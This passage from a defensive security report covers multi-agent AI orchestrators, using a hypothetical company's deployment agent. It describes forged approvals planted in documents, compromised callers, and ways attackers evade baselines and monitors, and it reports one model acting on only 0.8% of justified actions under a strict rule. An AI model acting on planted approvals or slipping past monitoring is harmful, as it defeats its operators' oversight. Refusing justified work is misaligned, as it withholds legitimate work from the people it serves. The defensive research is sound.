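The token gave no protection because the attacker could sign a valid one. Safin and colleagues conclude that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission". They ran this comparison with only one seed, but more seeds would be unlikely to change the result, which follows from the design. Signed tokens should still prevent forgery and reuse by an attacker without the secret, though the researchers did not test this.

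The policy check's result of zero unsafe actions needs more caution. In the main runs, the policy used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it was always right. They repeated the attack with a handwritten list of which actions were allowed on which resources, and again no unsafe action went through. But the same group wrote the tasks and the list, and the two agreed in all 60 cases. A company's real policy will have gaps. It also can't block a permitted action that someone requests for a bad reason. Larkfield's list of supported versions would block a return to last year's software, but not the release of a current version that an attacker had tampered with before the build system signed it.

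In a second attack, the researchers left the Validator in place and put a forged approval in a document. The Validator approved no unsafe actions, even with the Executor's checks off. But the forgery also led it to block many safe tasks, 59% with the checks off and 49% with them on. That difference is probably due to chance, because the checks run after the Validator's decision.

Adding another model call before the review, to remove claims of prior approval, reduced the share of blocked safe tasks from 49% to 7%. With this filter, the Validator approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, and the Executor's checks stopped them. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so the filter might do much worse against subtle ones. The policy check doesn't have that weakness because it never reads the document.

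### The authority cut

Larkfield could also require more than one signature. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much this helps. It separates three relations that are often confused: which agents can send each other messages, whose signatures can authorize an action, and which agents can ask a tool to perform it. In its example of a $100 expense claim, one agent may forward a signed approval and another may request the payment, even if neither has the right to approve the claim.

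For each action *x*, a policy defines one or more qualified sets, which are groups of signers whose joint approval is enough. The authority cut is the size of the smallest one:

*κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over every qualified set *Q* for *x*

If the build system alone can authorize a release, the only qualified set is {build system} and the cut is 1. An attacker who controls the build system can authorize anything the policy allows.

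Suppose Larkfield instead requires any two of the build system, a separate test service and the engineer on call. There are now three minimal qualified sets:

- {build system, test service}
- {build system, engineer}
- {test service, engineer}

Each qualified set contains two signers, so the cut is 2 and control of the build system is no longer enough. But if Larkfield adds an emergency rule that lets the engineer release software alone, {engineer} also becomes a qualified set and the cut falls back to 1. This happens however strict the normal procedure is, because the attacker can choose the easiest route.

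The measure assumes that each signer controls its own credential, that honest signers do not approve false claims, and that the program that checks the signatures is sound. Zhu and colleagues note that shared credentials, reused signatures or a compromised checking program would invalidate the bound. If Larkfield kept the keys of all three signers in one password store, the calculated cut would still be 2, but an attacker would need to break into only one system.

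Zhu and colleagues tested the rule with Llama 4 Maverick. No false claim led to an action when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the cut, but every false claim did when the attacker controlled enough. This confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but it is weak evidence about models in general because Llama was the only model to pass the eligibility checks, which excluded others partly because of how they behaved.

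### What models request and what tools carry out

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave four models false claims with invalid proofs of authorization. A model could request the protected action, but the tool checked the proof before performing it.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
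| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column were certain in advance, because the tool was ordinary code that rejected every invalid proof. The more informative middle column shows that two of the models asked for the action in over half of the trials, so a company that relied on the model to notice a bad proof would be much better protected with some models than with others. After 257 of the tool's refusals, the researchers gave the model an accurate account of the facts, and it chose a safe way to continue every time.

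Another experiment examined whether information about a claim's source helps a model decide. Each of 60 tasks had two versions, one where the claim was true and one where it was false. The model received the same text in both. The table shows how often three models requested the action, with the figure for false claims first.

| Information with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Llama 4 Maverick |
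|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 56.7% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| A verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope source details | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 46.7% / 48.3% |
| Metadata that gives no authority | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 83.3% | 95.0% / 98.3% |

No model could have told true claims from false ones here, since the text was identical, so the experiment measures willingness to act. Oddly, a verified identity stopped Nemotron from acting at all, while irrelevant metadata made it act more often. In an earlier experiment, a verified identity with delegated authority raised the rate at which both Claude and Nemotron requested the action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by a similar amount when it was true.

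Larkfield's engineers should therefore be careful about telling the deployment agent that the orchestrator has verified a sender. Even if true, this may make the agent too ready or too reluctant to act, and it doesn't help the agent find out whether version 8.3 passed its tests.

### Approvers who depend on the same thing

Requiring several people to approve a transfer can fail to prevent theft if one altered display misleads them all. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The attackers altered what the signers saw on screen, so all of them approved a transaction they didn't understand. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that the signers didn't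 verify the full details on their hardware device, which might have revealed the change.

In the April 2026 theft from KelpDAO, a signing service signed a false statement because the information it relied on was false. KelpDAO ran a bridge that moves tokens between blockchains. Before the bridge released tokens on one chain, it needed a signed statement about what had happened on the other. According to the *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) by LayerZero Labs, which ran the signing service, attackers tampered with two of the servers that supplied the service's information. They then flooded an outside provider with traffic, which left the service dependent on the altered servers. The service signed a statement confirming a forged message, and the bridge released tokens worth about $292 million.

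The bridge accepted a statement from this one verifier. KelpDAO had earlier required two, which would have forced the attackers to deceive or compromise both. LayerZero Labs has a commercial interest in stressing KelpDAO's choice of settings, and KelpDAO responded that LayerZero had approved them, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that LayerZero has since conceded that its verifier should not have acted alone for high-value transactions.

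The verifier already used a committee of servers that signed jointly, but this didn't help because they all depended on the same false information. Extra signatures protect against false content only if the signers check the facts through different sources.

### Approving a high-impact release

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. It recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. It also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out Larkfield's deployment agent.

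If Larkfield keeps the agent, it needs an independent policy check for releases. The check should run outside the orchestrator, because an attacker who took over the orchestrator could skip any check that runs there. The customers' servers could refuse to install software unless it came with a valid decision from a separate policy service. The engineers who edit the build system shouldn't also be able to edit that service's list of supported versions.

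The three signers need separately held keys. The build system and the test service could keep theirs on different machines with different administrators, and the engineer could keep theirs on a hardware device. If several approving agents run on the same model, their approvals have a similar weakness to signatures made with shared keys, because text that deceives one agent may well deceive the others.

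The second party also needs its own evidence. The test service should fetch and test the package itself instead of reading the build system's report. The engineer's device should display the package's hash so the engineer can compare it with the one the test service calculated. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that the action or the facts may change between approval and execution. Each approval should therefore include the package's hash, the list of servers and an expiry time, and the servers should check all three before installing anything.

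Requiring more approvals makes an attack harder but can also block genuine work. For illustration, the table uses a 1% chance that each signer is compromised and a 95% chance that each is available, independently of the others.

| Rule | Attacker can authorize a release | Enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1% | 95% |
| Both of two signers | 0.01% | 90.3% |
| Any two of three signers | 0.03% | 99.3% |

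Requiring two of three signers is a good compromise here, because one can be absent without stopping the release. But if all three rely on one display, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of altering it, the attacker's chance of success is at least 0.5% under any of these rules. Adding a fourth signer wouldn't lower that minimum.

A company can also adjust the approval rule to the risk. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), riskier changes need more approvals from a more varied group, and some reviewers have a veto. If a change has too few approvals to proceed and too few rejections to be refused, the system escalates the decision. Larkfield could give the test service a veto. The build system and the engineer then couldn't together release a package that had failed its tests, but a faulty test service could block every release.

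The most obvious drawback of human approval is the wait. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) warns that too many approvals make a system unusable and too few leave gaps. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes users who approve requests by reflex, and suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. At Larkfield, the policy service could allow a release to a test server automatically and require two signatures for a release to every customer. If the engineers misclassified an action, the agent could do serious damage without any review.

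Models may also respond badly to stricter rules. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 took only 0.8% of its opportunities for justified action under a two-of-three rule. They consider this a possible drawback of the rule. In a different test, Llama 4 Maverick completed every justified action under the same kind of rule, so Larkfield would have to measure the effect with its own agent.

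Emergencies create the strongest pressure to weaken the two-signature rule. If an attacker is exploiting a flaw in version 8.3, Larkfield may not want to wait for a second signature at 3 a.m. It could keep the rule by having a second engineer on call. It could also let any one engineer stop a release but not start one. An attacker with that engineer's key could then delay a security fix but couldn't install anything.

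## Can unexpected callers be found by recording who normally calls?

Larkfield's engineers could write their permission table from memory because only a few programs call their orchestrator. A company that has run an orchestrator for years may have hundreds of callers, including old scripts that nobody remembers writing. If it starts refusing every caller that isn't on a list, it will probably break something it depends on.

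A baseline is a record of which callers normally make which requests. Before a company enforces any rules, its engineers can use the baseline to help draft the list of permitted callers. Once the list is in force, they can compare new requests with the baseline and raise an alert when one looks unusual.

### Aitherium's default caller

Aitherium's *Caller Isolation* (2026) describes adding caller checks to AitherOS, the company's platform, which was already running. AitherOS has a central orchestrator with more than 50 routers, each handling a group of related requests. When Aitherium opened a demonstration chat to the public, it realized that a visitor might be able to reach routers that start agents or run shell commands, so it sorted callers into four types. "Platform" callers may do everything, demonstration and anonymous callers get none of the system's five permissions, and a paying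 customer's permissions depend mostly on the subscription.

Aitherium's own background jobs had never labeled their requests with a caller type. If the orchestrator had treated unlabeled requests as anonymous, every internal operation would have failed, so Aitherium made "platform" the default. This kept internal operations working, but it also gave full access to any request that missed the labeling step. Five routers had no labeling step, including those for starting agents and calling tools directly.

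Aitherium fixed these routers with a shared function that works out the caller's type, and wrote 91 tests for the new checks. But it kept the default, so a new router will treat every caller as the platform, much like the unguarded routes in Paperclip, unless its developer remembers to use the function. The function also relies partly on a request's address to decide whether it is local, so a program like Larkfield's compromised metrics collector could apparently get full access without forging anything.

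A safer transition would use a separate "unidentified" caller type that keeps its access for a limited time, with every use logged. Engineers could trace each record to a job, give that job an identity, and remove the type once no new records appear. Aitherium planned to log every decision about a caller but had not built the logging when it published the design in March 2026. Without such a log, a company can't safely remove the default because it can't tell which jobs rely on it.

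### From a log to an enforced list

Larkfield's orchestrator should record five things about each dispatch request:

- the caller's verified identity
- the operation
- the agent
- the message role that the caller's text goes into
- the delegation chain

The caller's identity must come from a credential the orchestrator has checked; otherwise the baseline records only what callers claim about themselves. Recording the message role would reveal a caller that normally asks questions but has started to write standing instructions. Recording the delegation chain helps because, as Tsegai, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out, every step in a chain of requests can look legitimate while the whole path violates the company's intentions.

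The engineers then turn the log into a graph that links each caller to the operations it has requested. Thousands of identical requests become a single link with a count. *Log2Policy* presents a way to automate this for microservices, the small programs that together make up one application, by building a graph from access logs and drafting authorization rules from it. After four weeks, Larkfield's graph might contain these links:

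| Caller | Operation | Agent | Role | Requests | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support application | Ask a question | Document agent | User | 61,400 | Expected |
| Nightly scheduler | List expiring contracts | Document agent | None | 28 | Expected |
| Build system | Release a version | Deployment agent | None | 74 | Expected |
| Finance report | Total last month's invoices | Document agent | None | 1 | Expected, but missing from the permission table |
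| Old test script | Ask a question | Document agent | User | 672 | Nobody knows what it is for |
| Metrics collector | Ask a question | Document agent | User | 19 | The collector has no reason to do this |

The counts alone would mislead. The finance report is genuine but ran only once, while the test script runs every hour for no known purpose. The collector's 19 questions may be the first sign that an attacker controls it. The owner of each program therefore has to confirm its links, and the engineers should leave out any link that nobody can explain.

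Software can shorten this review. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied logins between machines at the file-storage company Dropbox. Their program proposed a link as routine automation if it occurred about as often as an hourly job, appeared on at least half of the days, and used an account that didn't belong to an employee. Dropbox's security team then reviewed the proposals. About 30 links accounted for more than 16 million logins, so the team had only a short list to check. A person still has to check the proposals, because Larkfield's old test script could have qualified as routine under the same rule.

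After drafting the list, the engineers turn it on in report-only mode. The orchestrator checks each request against the list and logs those it would refuse, but lets them all through. If the finance report's row contains a mistake, the engineers learn of it from the log before it stops the finance department from getting its report.

Report-only mode doesn't stop an attacker, so Larkfield should use it no longer than necessary. It could enforce the deployment agent's rules immediately, since only the build system calls that agent and a malicious release would do the most damage. The document agent's rules could stay in report-only mode for a few more weeks.

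There is little evidence on how long to record. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before turning on alerts, but that advice is for detecting unexpected costs, not attacks. A payroll company may well have a program that prepares tax forms once a year, which four weeks of recording would miss.

After enforcement begins, a developer who needs a new link should ask for it before the program goes live, and its owner and a second engineer should confirm it. The engineers should also look for links that are no longer used. If the finance department stops running its report, for example, the old permission is useful only to an attacker.

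### Drafting the list from source code

Source code can reveal rare requests that a log misses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Policy Generation for Inter-Service Access Control of Microservices*, note that rules drawn from past activity are complete only if the record of that activity is complete. Their tool, AutoArmor, instead analyzes the code of microservices, extracts the requests they can send each other, and writes access rules that permit only those requests. In their example, which resembles Larkfield's, a compromised logging service in a medical application requests patients' records directly from another service.

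AutoArmor found all 755 requests in the code of 48 services from five open-source applications. It couldn't determine the web address for four of the requests, because the code took the address from an incoming request. The researchers then sent 3,038 unauthorized requests inside three of the applications. AutoArmor's rules blocked all of them and still let the applications' ordinary test traffic through.

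Larkfield would learn most by comparing the program's code with the log. Some requests in the code may be missing from the log because they belong to a yearly job. But a logged request that isn't in the code suggests that someone else is running code there, so the collector's questions would stand out.

The method assumes that the programmers are honest. It also suits conventional programs better than agents. An engineer can read the scheduler's code to find out what it will request, but an agent's model chooses its tool calls as it works. Reading the agent's code therefore can't tell the engineer which of the available tools it will use for a given task.

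### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be right about almost every request and still produce mostly false alarms. Imagine a large company whose orchestrator receives 2 million calls a day, 5 of them hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile calls and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 4.5 hostile calls and flags about 200 harmless ones:

share of alerts that are real = 4.5 / (4.5 + 200) ≈ 2.2%

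The company's analysts would investigate about 45 alerts for each real attack. Catching all five hostile calls would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks only to 2.4%, while reducing the false alarm rate would help far more.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 2.2% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 18% |
| 0.0001% | 2 | 69% |

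People often judge a test by its accuracy without considering how rare the thing it tests for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation with 1 million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still respond to them.

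Axelsson assumed these figures and called for real measurements to replace them. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, as long as attacks are a tiny fraction of the traffic.

### Alerts on new pairs

The company could get far fewer alerts by flagging only new pairs of caller and operation. Its 2 million daily calls might use only 2,000 such pairs. If developers introduce four new pairs a day without registering them first, the company gets four false alarms instead of 200. If two of the five hostile calls come from programs that have never made such a request, the alerts catch both, and a third of all alerts are real. The other three hostile calls use established pairs and cause no alert.

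If a compromised metrics collector requested a release, its first request would create a new pair. Once Larkfield enforces its list, the orchestrator will refuse that request anyway, but engineers can infer from the alert that someone has probably taken over the collector.

New pairs are a much noisier signal when people are the callers. At Dropbox, flagging every login link with no recent history would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month, even after the researchers removed routine automation. Most had ordinary explanations, such as an engineer on call, a new employee or someone back from a long vacation. Programs like the nightly scheduler vary less, so the method should work better for them, though none of these studies tested it on an orchestrator's callers.

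### Hopper's results at Dropbox

Ho and colleagues built Hopper to detect lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one internal machine to another. They started with 784 million logins over 15 months and removed records that didn't represent meaningful access, such as printing jobs, which left about 3.5 million.

Hopper looks for chains of logins in which someone switches to another account's credentials and then reaches a machine they have not used before from their own account. It doesn't treat a login as suspicious just because it is rare. When the records don't make clear whether someone switched credentials, Hopper ranks the chains by how unusual they are and raises only about as many alerts as the analysts have time to review.

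The researchers tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks and one by Dropbox's red team, the staff who attack the company as an exercise. It detected 309 of the 327, or 94.5%, and raised 3,560 false alarms over 13 months, about nine a day. The best earlier method raised nearly eight times as many false alarms when detecting the same number of attacks. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in that period, so the red team's attack was the only one analysts would have found by investigating every alert.

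Larkfield's orchestrator could apply the same idea by looking for delegation chains that end with more authority than the first party had. A log of verified delegation chains would also show who started each one. Dropbox's records didn't show this, so Hopper inferred it from the timing of logins, and its mistakes contributed to 19% of the false alarms from one of its two detectors and over 49% from the other.

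### Graphs of calls between services

Several research groups have trained models to detect unusual patterns in the calls between services. *From Load Tests to Live Streams* (Madabhushi, Kurup and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Amazon's Prime Video, which has more than 200 microservices. The system builds a graph for each minute, weighted by the number of calls, and flags a service whose place in the graph differs from normal. The researchers designed it to improve load tests and detect faults, not attacks.

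When the researchers artificially increased traffic between five services, the detector found 58% of the altered cases and flagged 0.08% of the normal ones, and 96% of its alerts were correct. If all three figures describe the same cases, about 3% of those cases were anomalies. With 5 anomalies in 2 million cases, as in the example above, fewer than 1 in 500 of the detector's alerts would be correct.

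The system also flagged one service for days after a routine code deployment changed its traffic. The researchers learned the reason only by asking the team that owned the service. At Larkfield, staff could explain many such flags without asking the owners if they kept a log of deployments alongside the log of callers.

The pattern of calls alone reveals little about many attacks. *Can Graph-Based Microservice Performance Detection Be Used for Microservice Intrusion Detection?* (Ma, 2026) reports an independent researcher's 50 trials on a small test shop with six services and five kinds of attack, which produced 21,438 requests. Ma trained a neural network to classify each request and measured its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score averaged 0.405 across the six classes when the network had only the path between services,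 and 0.777 when it also had logs and performance measurements.

Even with the extra data, the network found only 3.3% of the password-guessing requests, because they took the same path as an ordinary login. The network had little training, and a simpler method called a random forest scored 0.980 on the same data. But both learned from labeled examples of the attacks, which a company that has recorded only normal traffic doesn't have. Attacks also made up 63% of the requests, so the scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms a real company would get.

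### Agents whose calls vary by design

Departures from a fixed sequence of agents are easy to notice, but an orchestrator that chooses agents according to the task can take a different path every time without anything being wrong. This makes its behavior hard to check against a fixed list of paths. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the graph of paths that a system's design allows from the graph of what its agents actually do in a given run. Because normal paths can vary, its monitor uses a language model to judge whether each step makes sense. Two case studies, on an email assistant and Microsoft's Magentic-One, show that the monitor can detect attacks but don't measure how often it raises false alarms.

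*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents a whole task as a graph of plans, messages and tool calls, learns several typical patterns from harmless runs, and flags any run too far from all of them. On three public datasets of attacks and failures, it detected most of the bad runs while flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless ones.

That is a good result for a detector trained without examples of attacks. But at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a company running 100,000 tasks a day would still get 500 false alarms. The harmless training runs came from a separate collection, so Skynet may partly have detected differences between collections. Skynet also assumes that attackers can't forge an agent's identity. Larkfield can rely on that only if it has already dealt with authentication.

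Normal behavior can also vary between conversations. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore compares each agent with the theme of the current discussion instead of with one fixed standard. This might help with Larkfield's document agent, since a search for invoices would be odd in a conversation about notice periods, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had chosen the theme.

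Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, detect attacks using a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Against stealthy attacks, their method's F1 score was 0.22 higher than that of graph-based detectors when the agents worked synchronously. They argue that real agents often work asynchronously, which makes the graphs even less reliable.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also used activations, but to detect agents that quietly fail at a task. They had 660 runs of a customer service agent, 64 of them successful. Given one failed run and one successful run, their method ranked the failure as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 64% for choosing the longer transcript. A language model asked to judge the runs did no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend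 such a monitor only for deciding which runs people should review first, because most alerts would be false when failures are rare.

A detector based on the text of the conversation also fell from 81% to 55% on the same measure when a different model played the customer. A company that upgrades its model may therefore have to record a new baseline even if its callers haven't changed. A detector based on activations didn't have that problem in this test, but a company that uses a model through an API usually can't see its activations.

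### Attacks that fit the baseline

If an attacker controls the metrics collector before Larkfield starts recording, the collector's queries to the document agent become part of the baseline. Only the owner's review of the link, or a comparison with the source code, would expose them. Owners who have to confirm hundreds of links in an afternoon may approve them all.

If a baseline updates itself, a slowly growing attack can also become part of it. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tested an anomaly detector that compared an agent with its own recent behavior. As the agent's choice of tools drifted, the detector's score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the new behavior entered the baseline. The detector also didn't detect that delegation chains were getting longer, because it counted only tools. Larkfield's permission table doesn't adapt to a gradual attack, because it changes only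 when someone edits it.

A new caller does not stand out when the log records it under an identity it shares with other callers. For example, if the log records only the address of a load balancer, the collector's first request for a release looks like one more request from the load balancer.

Frequent deployments cause the opposite problem, because each new version may call something new. Li and colleagues point out that companies often run old and new versions of a service side by side during an upgrade, and that the two may need different permissions. If developers have to wait a week for each new link, they may ask for broad permissions in advance, and the baseline will contain many links that nobody uses. Larkfield could avoid this by having developers submit each new link with the code that needs it, so one reviewer can approve both.

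An attacker is hardest to detect when they use an expected caller within its normal pattern. In nine of the 18 attacks that Hopper missed, every login followed a route that a legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days, while the other nine involved wrong information about a machine or its owner. At Larkfield, an attacker who controls the build system could request a release on a Tuesday afternoon, when the build system normally requests one. The request would match the baseline, so Larkfield would have to rely on its independent policy check and second signature.

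Some misuse of an expected caller shows up in how much data it requests. If the support application normally looks up 300 different customers a day and suddenly looks up 9,000, an attacker may be copying contracts. A patient attacker could stay below any threshold, but would need weeks to copy them all.

### Responding to an unexpected caller

AWS treats baselines for how agents communicate as an advanced step, at level four of its five-level scale. Its *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking measures such as message rates, errors between each pair of agents, and new communication paths. It also tells customers to write down in advance who will investigate an alert and what they may do.

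AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes an automatic response to an agent that behaves suspiciously. The system saves a copy of the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations, then revokes its credentials, then notifies the workflows that depend on it. Saving the copy first prevents the shutdown from destroying evidence. If the system stopped the agent's process without revoking its credentials, the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions.

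Suppose the orchestrator refuses a release request from the metrics collector at 3 a.m. and alerts the engineer on call. Larkfield could adapt the AWS sequence like this:

1. The orchestrator blocks every further request under the collector's identity. The collector's certificate could remain valid for up to an hour, so the orchestrator has to reject the name itself.
2. The engineer saves a copy of the collector's memory and disk, along with the orchestrator's log.
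3. The engineer cuts the collector off from the network and deletes its SPIRE entry, so it can't get a new certificate.
4. The engineer asks the collector's owner whether anyone changed it, by phone, because an attacker may be able to read or answer messages sent through the company's systems.
5. The engineer searches the log for every earlier task with the collector in its delegation chain, stops any that are still running, and checks what the finished ones changed, including any notes in an agent's memory.
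6. The team rebuilds the collector from clean code, and two people approve its return.

AWS also recommends that more than one person authorize the return of a quarantined agent, and that companies rehearse the whole procedure every quarter. The log needs protection because an attacker may try to delete it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends storing the log on a separate system and linking each entry to the previous one with a hash, so that anyone can detect a missing or altered entry.

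The order of the steps can depend on the agent. If an alert concerns a deployment agent during a release, saving its memory first gives it more time to install software. *SoK* suggests measures short of a full shutdown, such as pausing the agent's tools, switching it to a simulation mode or requiring a person's approval. Larkfield could pause the deployment agent's tools immediately and then save its memory.

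AWS favors automatic containment because an agent can do hours of damage before a person responds. But a company with 200 false alarms a day would harm itself more than most attackers would if it automatically blocked the caller each time. An attacker could also imitate suspicious behavior to make Larkfield shut off its own build system. Automatic blocking is best kept for clear cases, such as a program requesting a release when it has never done so before. If the support application starts asking more questions, a person should review the change before anything is blocked, since many customers may be asking about a price increase.

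Many alerts will have innocent causes. If the finance department has moved its report to a new program without telling anyone, the engineer should confirm this with the program's owner, add the new link through the normal review and remove the old one. The engineer shouldn't just silence the alert, because the next unexpected request from that program might come from an attacker.
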